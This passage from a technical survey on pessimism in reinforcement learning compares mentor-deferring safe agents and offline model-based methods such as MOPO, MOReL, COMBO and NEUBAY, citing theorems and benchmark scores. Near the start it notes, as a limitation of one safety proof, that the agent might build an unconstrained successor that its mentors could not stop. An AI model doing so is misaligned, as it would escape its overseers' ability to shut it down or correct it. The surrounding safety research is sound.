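which is −1 or less if L is large enough. The agent's value just before it acts equals the value of its best action. If the best action were one that triggers E, the value would already be −1 or less, and a mentor would be in control.

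Cohen and Hutter alter only the true model, so their proof needs the true model to keep enough posterior probability. Ebtekar and Cohen alter every model in the mixture at once, which removes this condition. Their argument also covers the moment after a mentor has triggered E, when the agent immediately yields to a mentor, who can take precautions or shut it down.

A single precedent doesn't always end the protection. The agent's own plan can trigger E for the n-th time only if

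n · (log₂(n+1))² > L · 2^(−K(E)−C).

If the right-hand side is 100, mentors must be responsible for the first nine occurrences, and the agent may cause the tenth.

### Paying for a larger L

If we ignore C, L must be at least 1,024 to protect against an event that takes 10 bits to describe, and about 10³⁰ for an event that takes 100 bits. The true figures are higher because each bit in C doubles them. The size of C depends on the programming language.

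A larger L makes the agent more dependent on its mentors and slower to match them. The bound on safety handovers grows in proportion to L, and the main part of the regret bound grows as L². With one mentor, L = 99, γ = 0.9 and w = 0.01, the regret bound is uninformative until about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ steps, because before then it exceeds T, the largest possible value of the sum. At L = 999, this takes about a million times longer. An actual agent could learn much faster than these upper bounds suggest, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether a workable compromise exists.

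They acknowledge other limitations. No computer can run the agent as defined, and a restricted version similar to the 2020 agent would still be very slow. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't reach achievements that are simple to describe but beyond its mentors. More adventurous mentors could help, if someone can verify that they are safe.

The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took over from the agent might be unable to stop it. The safety result would cover this case only if a short enough program could recognise when the agent is building such a successor.

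### The rates compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, which are often large enough to make the bounds uninformative at realistic lengths. The last column therefore shows only how the rates differ for a million steps and n = 1. Kosoy's agent asks least often because it starts with a short list of hypotheses, each of which makes definite predictions about the advisor. The losses measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

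| Agent | Environment | What the mentor must do | Loss over T steps | Requests | For a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | finitely many states; one of N listed hypotheses is true | never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | T^(3/4), against the best policy from the start | T^(1/4) | 32 |
| Cohen and colleagues | any, without resets | follow a policy in a known countable class | no reward; very unlikely events stay unlikely | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
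| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | a sequence of inputs, each with some risk of catastrophe | follow a policy in a known, learnable class that carries over to similar inputs | added risk of catastrophe of T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 100,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | infinitely many states; permanent effects | the same as in 2024 | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), against the mentor from the start | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 32,000 |
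| Ebtekar and Cohen | any that a program can simulate | avoid the disaster in question, even after other policies have acted | T^(2/3) in squared shortfalls, against the best mentor from the present position | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

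## Benchmark experiments with penalised world models

Most experiments on pessimism use simulated robots. The most widely used collection of tasks and datasets is D4RL, released in 2020. In its locomotion tasks, the two-legged halfcheetah and walker2d and the one-legged hopper earn reward mainly for moving forward. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes the four kinds of dataset it uses for each robot.

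| Dataset | Where the data come from |
|---|---|
| Random | one million steps of an untrained policy |
| Medium | one million steps of a partly trained policy |
| Medium-replay ("mixed" in early papers) | everything recorded while a policy trained up to a set level |
| Medium-expert | one million steps of a fully trained policy and one million of a weaker one |

To compare robots, researchers convert total rewards into a normalised score,

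100 × (reward of the learned policy − reward of a random policy) / (reward of an expert − reward of a random policy),

so a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Scores above 100 are possible. A robot that falls starts its next episode upright, so these tests measure lost reward and not lasting harm.

D4RL also includes Adroit, in which a robotic arm with 28 degrees of freedom handles objects, and AntMaze, in which a simulated ant must navigate a maze and gets little reward before the goal. A second collection, NeoRL, uses the same three running and walking robots. According to Ni and colleagues, its data come from more deterministic policies and therefore cover a narrower range of actions. NeoRL grades its datasets as low, medium and high.

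### MOPO: a penalty on imagined reward

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, plans with the penalised reward r − λu. It works as follows:

1. Train seven neural networks on the dataset. Each predicts the next state and reward as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Keep the five that predict held-out records best.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy act in the model for one or five steps.
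3. Subtract λu from each imagined reward, where u is the largest spread that any of the networks predicts.
4. Improve the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, using 5 percent recorded steps and 95 percent imagined ones. Then return to step 2.

The theory behind the penalty starts from an exact formula for the model's error. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy and V̂(π) its value in the learned model. Suppose the policy runs in the model for j steps and in the real world from then on. Raising j by one changes the total only through the prediction at that one step, and adding up all these changes gives

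V̂(π) − V(π) = γ · E[ Σ γᵗ G(s_t, a_t) ],

where the expectation follows π through the model. G(s,a) is the average value of the next state under the model's prediction minus its average under the truth. If λu is at least γ|G| everywhere, the penalised value is a lower bound on the true one. The argument used for bandits then gives

V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2λ·ε_u(π) for every policy π,

where ε_u(π) is the discounted total of u that π meets in the model.

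G depends on the true value function, which nobody can compute, so Yu and colleagues replace it with a worst case. For rewards between 0 and r_max, setting λ = γr_max/(1−γ) is enough if u is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so a distance of just over 0.01 cancels the largest possible reward. The robot simulator is deterministic, and the total variation distance between its single outcome and the model's bell curve is always 1, however accurate the curve. A valid penalty would therefore subtract 99 at every step. Yu and colleagues also offer a version that measures distance between states, but it requires a limit on how quickly value changes from state to state, which they describe as generally impossible to verify.

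Their program uses the predicted spread instead, with λ between 0.5 and 5 on the D4RL datasets. They say that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies it as an "aleatory" estimator, meaning that it estimates randomness in the outcome rather than model uncertainty. A deterministic simulator has no such randomness, so a wide spread has to come from what the network failed to learn. In a hospital, the same penalty would count against any treatment with unpredictable results, even if the data contained 10,000 records of it.

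MOPO had the highest score on six of the twelve datasets in its paper, including all three medium-replay sets. On the hopper's medium-replay data it scored 67.5, compared with 49.8 for the same method without a penalty and 11.8 for imitation. But on the hopper's medium-expert data, MOPO scored 23.7, while the version without a penalty scored 56.0 and imitation scored 111.9. The theorem guarantees a policy nearly as good as the expert's if u is small along the expert's path, so either u was large there or the search for a policy failed. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also states that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance when the dataset contains it.

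MOPO did better on tasks that differed from the recorded ones. Yu and colleagues took data from a simulated cheetah learning to run and recomputed the rewards to favour jumping. Under the new rewards, MOPO's policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 1,070 for the best method without a world model. They also used data from a simulated ant learning to run straight ahead to train policies for running at an angle. At 30 degrees, MOPO scored 2,531 against 2,312 for the best recorded episode. At 45 degrees it scored below the best recorded episode, and at 60 degrees it scored 841 against 1,954. In a simulator of HIV treatment, MOPO scored 13,485, compared with 15,986 for the best recorded episode and 25,716 for an agent that could experiment.

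### MOReL: ending the rollout

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues developed a stricter method, *MOReL* (2020), at the same time. It divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be within total variation distance α of the truth. In the pessimistic model, an unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a large negative reward.

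Their theorem compares a policy's value in this model, V_p(π), with its true value. For rewards between −R_max and R_max, and a known distribution of starting states, it gives

V_p(π) ≤ V(π) + 2γR_max·α/(1−γ)²,

V_p(π) ≥ V(π) − 2γR_max·α/(1−γ)² − (2R_max/(1−γ)) · E[γ^T],

where T is the number of steps before π first takes an unknown action in the real world. The last term is the price of pessimism. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, values range from −100 to 100. A policy that enters unknown territory after 100 steps may lose up to 73 from its estimate, but one that gets there after 500 steps loses at most 1.3.

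The term with α is harder to keep small. At α = 0.01 it equals 198, so the upper bound rules out almost nothing, and reducing it to 2 requires α = 0.0001. As with MOPO, the deterministic simulator is also a problem, because no state-action pair would ever count as known if the model's predictions were Gaussian.

In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. They call a state-action pair unknown if any two networks predict next states that are further apart than a threshold. In one hopper experiment they varied this threshold, expressed here as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset.

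| Threshold | Value in the pessimistic model | Value in the real task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No limit | 3,656 | 2,810 |

For thresholds up to 1, the model's estimate of the reward is below the real reward, as a pessimistic estimate should be. Above 1, the model overestimates the policy's reward. Too much pessimism reduced reward more than none at all, with the strictest threshold giving a result 42 percent below the best and no limit giving one 22 percent below. Kidambi and colleagues attribute the 42 percent loss partly to abrupt endings, which make the reward change sharply from one policy to the next and so make the search for a good policy slow or noisy.

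Planning without safeguards often did as well as the leading methods that used no world model, but its policies could quickly get worse after a few hundred rounds of improvement. Learning stayed stable with the HALT state. The results still depended heavily on data quality. The hopper scored 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with data from an untrained one.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likens MOPO's deductions to the LCB rule and contrasts them with MOReL's cut-off. A deduction lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, while a cut-off does not. The paper also proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that learns the reward function instead of taking it as given. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off rollouts in the same way as MOReL, but with a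 final reward of zero. Whether zero is pessimistic depends on the task. The hopper gets positive rewards for moving, so stopping early lowers its total reward. If a task instead gives −1 per step until the agent finds an exit, stopping early with zero is the best available outcome, and the agent would head straight for unfamiliar states.

### CQL and COMBO: lowering unfamiliar values

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, has neither a world model nor an estimate of uncertainty. It builds pessimism into the fitting of the Q-function. As Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, present it, CQL minimises

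c · ( average Q of actions drawn from a broad distribution μ − average Q of recorded actions ) + ½ · ( average squared distance from the usual target ).

For a table of values, setting the derivative to zero shows what one round of this does:

Q(s,a) = target − c · ( μ(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1 ).

Suppose there are five actions and μ gives each the same probability. The estimate for an action that the behaviour policy takes 5 percent of the time drops by 3c, while the estimate for one it takes half the time rises by 0.6c. These amounts depend on how common the action is, not on the number of records, so CQL's penalty stays the same as records accumulate unless the user lowers c, whereas a confidence margin shrinks. If an action never occurs in the data, nothing stops its estimate in a table from falling without limit. A neural network restrains the fall, because changing the value of one action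 also changes the values of similar ones.

COMBO applies the same idea to a learned world model. It lowers the values of states and actions that the current policy visits in the model and raises those in the dataset. Let ρ be the share of the policy's time in the model that it spends on a pair, d the pair's share of the dataset, and f the fraction of real data in training. The corresponding formula is

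Q(s,a) = target − c · (ρ − d) / ( f·d + (1−f)·ρ ).

With f = 0.5, a pair absent from the data loses 2c. A pair three times as common in the data as on the policy's path gains c, so its value may well be too high. The estimate is therefore pessimistic on average along the policy's path, but not for every pair. Pessimism on average is enough for the main result, that COMBO maximises a lower bound on the policy's expected reward. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy improves on the behaviour policy, and they give conditions under which COMBO's lower bound is tighter than CQL's.

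The penalty must be strong enough to outweigh errors in the model and the data, but nothing in the dataset shows how strong that is. The program also replaces each exact minimisation with a few small adjustments to a network, and mixes recorded states into ρ because this made training more stable.

### RAMBO: a model trained against the agent

Uehara and Sun proved a guarantee for the policy with the highest worst-case value over a set of models, but they had no practical way to find that policy. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, tried to approximate it with neural networks. Their set contains every model whose average squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, measured on the dataset, is at most ξ. If the true model is in the set, a policy's lowest value over the set is a lower bound on its true value. Models in the set can predict anything for actions the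 data don't cover.

It is unclear how to find the worst model in such a set, so RAMBO alternates between two kinds of training. First the policy changes to earn more reward in the model. Then the model's parameters change to reduce that reward, in the direction opposite to

E[ ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a) ) · ∇ log P(s′, r | s, a) ].

The term in brackets is negative when an imagined outcome is worse than the agent expects on average, so the step makes such outcomes more likely. Suppose the model gives the hopper a 10 percent chance of falling after a certain jump. This training raises that probability. If the dataset contains many similar jumps without a fall, the requirement to predict the data lowers it again. If the dataset contains no such jumps, the probability stays high and the policy learns to avoid the jump.

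The bound applies to the worst model in the set, but alternating small steps may find a model that is bad without being the worst. The policy's value in that model can be higher than its value in the worst model, and may then also be higher than its value in the real environment. The adversary also depends on the agent's value estimates, since Rigter and colleagues use one learned value function to train both. If that function wrongly rates a fall as harmless, training won't push the model to predict more falls.

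### Scores then and now

The method with the best reported results changed quickly in the early experiments. In 2020, Kidambi and colleagues reported average D4RL scores of 64.4 for MOReL, 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. In 2021, Yu, Kumar and colleagues reported that COMBO scored highest on nine of the twelve datasets. In 2022, Rigter and colleagues reported that RAMBO outperformed the leading methods.

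Ni and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, and their own agent uses no penalty. The table averages their figures over the three robots. MOBILE (2023) and ADMPO, SUMO and VIPO (all 2025) are pessimistic methods with a world model.

| Method | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 14.0 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 100.3 | 61.6 |
| COMBO | 21.2 | 66.9 | 77.8 | 101.5 | 66.8 |
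| RAMBO | 24.4 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 68.9 |
| MOPO | 25.9 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | 29.7 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 112.0 | 80.0 |
| ADMPO | 33.4 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 110.4 | 81.0 |
| SUMO | 31.2 | 88.1 | 94.4 | 112.4 | 81.5 |
| VIPO | 32.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 113.6 | 83.6 |

The newer methods gained most on medium and medium-expert data, the narrower datasets on which the original MOPO was weakest. VIPO leads MOPO by about 20 points on these datasets. On random data, even the best method closes only a third of the gap between a random policy and an expert.

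MOPO's average is almost twice what it was in the 2020 comparison. The newer table uses a later version of the datasets, and other researchers may have tuned the method differently, so the increase doesn't measure progress in the algorithm. For the same reason, differences of one or two points among the leading methods mean little.

Other tests are harder. The best average on the NeoRL locomotion tasks is 73.3, again for VIPO. The best averages for methods with a world model are 64.9 on AntMaze and 28.1 on Adroit. Ni and colleagues explain that the mazes combine narrow data with frequent physical contact, which is hard to model, and offer little reward to learn from. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a different policy-learning algorithm and applies the combination to real robots.

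### Does disagreement measure error?

In a simulator, researchers can replace the estimated error with the true error. Yu, Thomas and colleagues did this for MOPO. They also compared the predicted spread with ensemble disagreement, which is the distance between the average prediction and that of the most deviant network. The figures are total rewards, and a dash means they could not compute the true error.

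| Penalty | Halfcheetah, replay data | Walker2d, replay data | Halfcheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Predicted spread | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |

When the policy had to leave the data, it succeeded only with the penalty. On the halfcheetah's replay data, the penalty didn't change the average reward, but penalising by the predicted spread reduced the standard deviation between runs from 429 to 35. Penalising by the true error instead of the predicted spread raised the reward by 9 percent on that dataset but lowered it by 5 percent on the jumping task. So a better estimate of error would have added little on these tasks.

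Ni and colleagues also find that disagreement rises with error. For a halfcheetah model, they report a coefficient of 0.80 between estimated uncertainty and the error accumulated over a rollout. They tested the model on its training dataset, which is the easiest case. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, however, found uncertainty estimates inaccurate on tasks that required new behaviour, so they designed COMBO without them.

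A high correlation would not be enough for the proofs, which need u to cover the error everywhere. Exceptions matter more than they seem to, because the search for a policy favours plans with high imagined reward and a low penalty, including plans that reach places where all the networks make the same mistake. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the penalty too.

An ensemble gives more protection against overestimation when its members' errors are independent. Suppose K networks estimate the same value, each with a normally distributed error centred on zero, and the agent uses the lowest estimate. That estimate is too high only if all K are. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 1/2^K, or about 0.1 percent for ten networks. If the errors have a correlation of one half, the probability is 1/(K+1), or about 9 percent for ten networks, and reducing it to 0.1 percent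 would take 999 networks.

Errors can easily be correlated across networks, because the networks learn from the same records. Ensembles of Q-functions have a further source of correlation. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which every member trains towards a target computed from the ensemble's average minus a penalty. If that target is 5 too high, all the members learn a value that is 5 too high, and their disagreement doesn't reveal the error.

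Disagreement between Q-functions has an advantage over disagreement between world models. It is measured in units of value, so an error about the next state counts only if it affects future reward. The disadvantage is the computation needed to train many networks. Nguyen and colleagues reduce it by giving all members of the ensemble one large shared set of weights and adding a few individual weights to each. They use the lowest member's estimate as the pessimistic one, so adding members makes it more pessimistic. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the lowest of two estimates is on average 0.56σ below the mean, the lowest of ten 1.54σ and the lowest of a hundred 2.51σ. They argue that their design measures uncertainty as accurately as separate networks do, although a mistake in the shared weights affects every member.

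*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses only the two Q-functions that most algorithms already have. It takes their average as the estimate and half the gap between them as the uncertainty, then subtracts the uncertainty from the average with a weight of 1, which gives the smaller of the two values. This is a weak lower bound, because even with independent errors it lies above the truth a quarter of the time. However, the method needs little extra computation, and the paper reports that adding it to two existing algorithms improved their D4RL results.

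### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The penalty derived in the proofs is too large to use, so researchers have to choose a smaller one. In the original MOPO experiments, the best penalty coefficient λ for the hopper was 5 on medium data and 1 on the other three kinds. The right value depends on both the robot and the kind of dataset.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues mostly chose between two values of λ and two rollout lengths, and reported the combination that performed best in the simulator. Kidambi and colleagues also set MOReL's parameters by running policies in the real environment. More recently, Ni and colleagues write that they tuned their method on its final performance in the true environment, that this is common in offline benchmarking, and that the methods they compare it with were tuned the same way.

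A truly offline user cannot choose settings this way, because trying four settings with three training runs each means testing twelve policies in the real environment. A hospital would have to use twelve unproven treatment policies on patients, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

Picking the best of several noisy results also inflates the score. MOPO's results on the hopper's replay data had a standard deviation of 24.7 across runs. If four settings were equally good and each had three such runs, the best average would be about 15 points too high. Fresh runs of the chosen setting would remove this inflation, but the choice would still rely on information an offline user doesn't have.

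Choosing the setting with the highest value in the learned model can be done offline, but it can select a setting that performs poorly in the real environment. In the MOReL experiment on the hopper, it would have selected the version without any limit, which had the highest value in the model and the second-lowest in the real environment. Kidambi and colleagues advise increasing pessimism when the model's value is well above the real one, but checking this requires access to the real environment.

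Yu, Kumar and colleagues object to tuning with real runs and give COMBO a rule that uses only the dataset. The rule subtracts the average Q-value of recorded states and actions from that of imagined ones, and picks the setting with the lowest difference. This guards against overestimation. But a stronger penalty directly lowers the difference, so the rule tends to favour the most pessimistic setting on the list and can't be used to tell when a setting is too cautious. Another option is to fix the setting in advance, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* does by using the same weight for all its tests.

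One could also hold back some of the records and use them to estimate each policy's value by importance sampling, as Thomas and colleagues did. That works for short episodes, but the robots' episodes last up to 1,000 steps. If a policy makes each recorded action 10 percent more likely than the behaviour policy did, a single full-length episode has an importance weight of about 10⁴¹.

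## Experiments that weaken or remove the penalty

All the methods in the last comparison of D4RL scores deliberately keep their value estimates low, but Ni and colleagues ran the same tasks with an agent that doesn't. They call it NEUBAY, for "neutral Bayesian", because it maximises value averaged over plausible world models, as did their agent that tried the unseen arm.

### One model per imagined run

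NEUBAY works as follows:

1. Train 100 neural networks on the dataset to predict the next state and reward, and treat them as equally probable models of the world.
2. Draw one network at random, and take a recorded episode up to some random step.
3. Let the policy act in that network from there on. Stop when the episode ends, or when the networks disagree about a step more than they do anywhere in the dataset.
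4. Improve the policy on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps, with no deduction for uncertainty. Then return to step 2.

Methods in MOPO's family pick a network at random at each imagined step. NEUBAY keeps the same network for a whole rollout because its policy remembers everything since the start of the episode. For example, a robot might slip more in one network's simulation than in another's. A policy that remembers the last few steps can infer which simulation it is in and adjust the robot's gait. If the network changed at every step, there would be no consistent dynamics for the policy to infer.

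### Why long rollouts curb overestimation

MOPO's rollouts last one or five steps, while NEUBAY's commonly last between 64 and 512, and some run for the full 1,000 steps of an episode. Ni and colleagues argue that an agent without a penalty needs these long rollouts, though many researchers avoid them because a model's errors accumulate.

The reason lies in how the agent estimates the value of an action from a rollout of H steps. It adds up the imagined rewards and then adds the value function's guess about everything after the last step:

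r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H Q(last state, next action).

The guessed value of a rollout's last state is the part of the estimate most likely to be too high. With short rollouts, the agent keeps using the values of these last states as targets without ever training them, so nothing corrects them. If γ = 0.99 and the guess is 50 too high, this error adds 48.5 to the estimate after 3 steps of imagined reward, 3.8 after 256 steps, and 0.3 after 512 steps.

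The formula measures error against the policy's value in the sampled network, which may differ from the policy's value in the real world. Long rollouts therefore rely on the model instead of the value function. To keep the model usable over hundreds of steps, Ni and colleagues add layer normalisation, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step by rescaling the network's internal signals. Without it, the predicted states of a simulated cheetah began to diverge after about ten steps.

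The table shows average scores on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets for different ways of ending a rollout. The figures for fixed lengths are averages of the scores Ni and colleagues give for each dataset.

| When the rollout ends | Average score |
|---|---|
| After 3 steps | 14.8 |
| After 10 steps | 24.8 |
| After 256 steps | 70.6 |
| When disagreement exceeds the largest in the dataset | 80.1 |
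| When it exceeds the level that 99 percent of the dataset stays under | 45.1 |
| When it exceeds the level that 90 percent of the dataset stays under | 22.5 |

Most of the gain comes from length alone, and the cut-off adds about ten points to the best fixed length.

### Whether the cut-off is a form of caution

MOReL also ends a rollout where its networks disagree, but it then assigns a large negative reward, so a stricter threshold makes it more pessimistic. NEUBAY instead uses its value function to estimate the rewards that would have followed, without subtracting a penalty. A stricter threshold shortens the rollouts and gives this estimate more weight, which makes the agent more optimistic. At the strictest setting in the table, the policies scored 5 or less on 16 datasets, and the estimated values were far above the rewards the policies earned.

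The cut-off is a precaution against model error, because it stops the agent from relying on predictions unlike any in the data. It isn't pessimism in the sense of ranking policies by a low estimate of their value.

NEUBAY has other restraints, however. Ni and colleagues tune the weight of recorded steps against imagined ones, and describe a high weight as a softened way of limiting trust in the model. They also slow the training of the policy's memory, partly to reduce overestimation. The learning algorithm, REDQ, uses the lowest of several value estimates as its target, a common safeguard in online learning. Ni and colleagues don't count such general safeguards as conservatism, so they claim that NEUBAY lacks *explicit* conservatism.

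### Results by kind of data

NEUBAY averages 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, compared with 83.6 for VIPO, the best pessimistic method. It trails the best world-model methods by more on the other benchmarks, scoring 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL, 21.1 against 28.1 on Adroit and 28.8 against 64.9 on AntMaze. It has the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these leads are statistically significant. On the walker's medium data, for example, it scores 106.4, compared with 95.5 for the best earlier method.

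Ni and colleagues sort the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by coverage. They count NEUBAY as "among the best" if it does not differ significantly from the top method in a statistical test.

| Kind of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This broadly fits the theory that pessimism helps most when the data cover one decent policy and little else, and least when they contain no good policy to stay close to. But under this test, a method whose scores vary widely between runs can fall well short of the best score without the difference being significant. On the hopper's random data, NEUBAY scored 24.5 against a best score of 33.4, and the difference isn't significant because NEUBAY's six runs had a standard deviation of 28.5.

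The locomotion scores are also a weak test of whether learning during deployment helps. When Ni and colleagues replaced NEUBAY's policy with one that takes only the current state as input, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. They suggest that a single observation often gives the agent enough information about which model it is in. Memory mattered far more in the mazes, where the layout is uncertain. Without it, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four maze tasks where NEUBAY had any real success.

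### Putting the penalty back

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and left the rest of the design unchanged. They divided the disagreement at each imagined step by its average over the dataset, multiplied the result by λ and subtracted that from the reward. At λ = 1, a step with average disagreement loses one unit of reward. The Adroit and AntMaze rows include only tasks on which NEUBAY scored clearly above zero.

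| Benchmark | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, 3 tasks | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, 4 tasks | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, a small penalty makes no difference to scores on D4RL locomotion and a large one lowers them, but the effect varies widely between datasets. On the hopper's medium data, the score rose from 54.2 without a penalty to 105.8 at λ = 0.2, but was only 52.2 at λ = 0.04 and 74.0 at λ = 1. On the hopper's random data, λ = 0.04 worked best, raising the score from 24.5 to 48.2. On the halfcheetah's random data, the score fell from 37.0 without a penalty to 1.2 at λ = 5.

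Choosing the best of the five settings for each D4RL locomotion dataset would give an average of 86.8, higher than VIPO's, but an offline user couldn't make this choice. Nearly all of the improvement comes from those two hopper datasets. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty.

The mazes differ because the ant receives no reward until it reaches the goal, so even a small deduction at each step can outweigh the reward at the end. This may be why every penalty made the results worse. LEQ, which scored 64.9 there, is also pessimistic. Instead of deducting an amount for disagreement, it uses a lower expectile, an average that gives more weight to worse outcomes. NEUBAY's failures in the mazes are therefore not evidence for or against pessimism. Its ants often stayed near the start or ran into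 walls, which Ni and colleagues blame partly on limited exploration.

The best rollout length also depends on the penalty. Ni and colleagues compare NEUBAY with ADM-v2, a 2026 method that simulates whole episodes and subtracts a penalty. ADM-v2's longest rollouts helped most under strong penalties and could do harm under light ones. Ni and colleagues say that designers can add the uncertainty penalty back to NEUBAY for safety-critical uses.

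### Posterior sampling with a pull towards the data

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PSPO, another method without an uncertainty penalty. PSPO trains ten world models and samples from them to generate imagined steps, giving each model a weight proportional to exp(−cF), where c is 1 in the main experiments. F measures how badly the agent's current value estimates fit that model's predictions. It is the average squared difference, over a batch of states and actions, between the current estimate and the reward plus the discounted value of the next states that the model predicts.

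If one model has F = 1 and another has F = 3, the first gets about seven times the weight. These weights are an unusual posterior because they change with the agent's value estimates, even if no new data arrive. A model can gain weight because its predictions fit a mistaken value estimate. The weights can also become very concentrated. On three halfcheetah datasets, the effective number of models was between 1.3 and 2.0 out of ten, so the method came close to relying on a single model. On the corresponding hopper datasets, it was between 3.3 and 7.5.

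PSPO also keeps a pull towards a reference policy μ, which Lin and colleagues describe as the behaviour policy of the dataset. At each step it subtracts α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned policy and μ, a measure of how far the two sets of action probabilities differ. The best policy under this rule is

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α).

If the reference policy takes one action 99.9 percent of the time and another 0.1 percent, the rare action needs a value advantage of about 6.9α before the learned policy takes it half the time. If the reference policy never takes an action, the learned policy never takes it either, however high its estimated value. This restraint depends on what the doctors or the recorded robot usually did, and it applies even where all ten models agree.

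On 18 D4RL datasets, PSPO averaged 91.2 and had the highest score on 13, while PMDB, the strongest pessimistic method in the comparison, averaged 88.2. Removing the pull lowered PSPO's score on every dataset, by between 5 and 79 percent. Applying these reductions to the individual scores gives an average of about 76, well below PMDB's. The experiment therefore supports replacing pessimism with the pull, but not acting on the averaged models alone.

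Lin and colleagues call the method "pessimism-free" and note that its models predict higher returns than the policy achieves. The real returns still rose almost steadily during training. A user without access to the real environment would see only the inflated prediction, whereas a valid lower bound would at least give a return that the policy is sure to reach.

The proof that the alternating updates of weights, values and policy converge covers only models that almost agree. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, and α = c = 1, it requires the largest possible mismatch between a value function and a model's targets, multiplied by the largest disagreement between two models' targets, to be below about 0.0001.

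### A bandit with a trap

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested pessimism where a bad choice has much worse consequences than a fall in the robot benchmarks. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true one. Such an agent averages over the possibilities it can assign probabilities to and takes the worst case over the rest.

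The bandit has two arms, one with a success rate of 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, nothing else can happen. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm may also bring a reward of −1,000. Unlike the worst-case agent, the Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky, and they pick the arm with the highest expected reward at each step. The reported regrets imply that each run has 100 pulls and that, in a risky world, each pull of the better arm has a 1 percent chance of bringing the −1,000 reward.

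| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the worst-case agent does exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior. Each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, and both typically pull it once. The misinformed Bayesian has a median regret of about 63 such pulls. A pull without a catastrophe is nearly as likely in a risky world as in a safe one, so the agent learns little about the danger until one happens.

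When most worlds are safe, the worst-case agent has a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm. It learns which arm has the higher success rate and then avoids it, because that arm would be the trap in a risky world. The Bayesian agent loses almost nothing in a typical run. It would lose about 600 in a risky world, but only 1 percent of worlds are risky, so this adds about 6 to its average regret.

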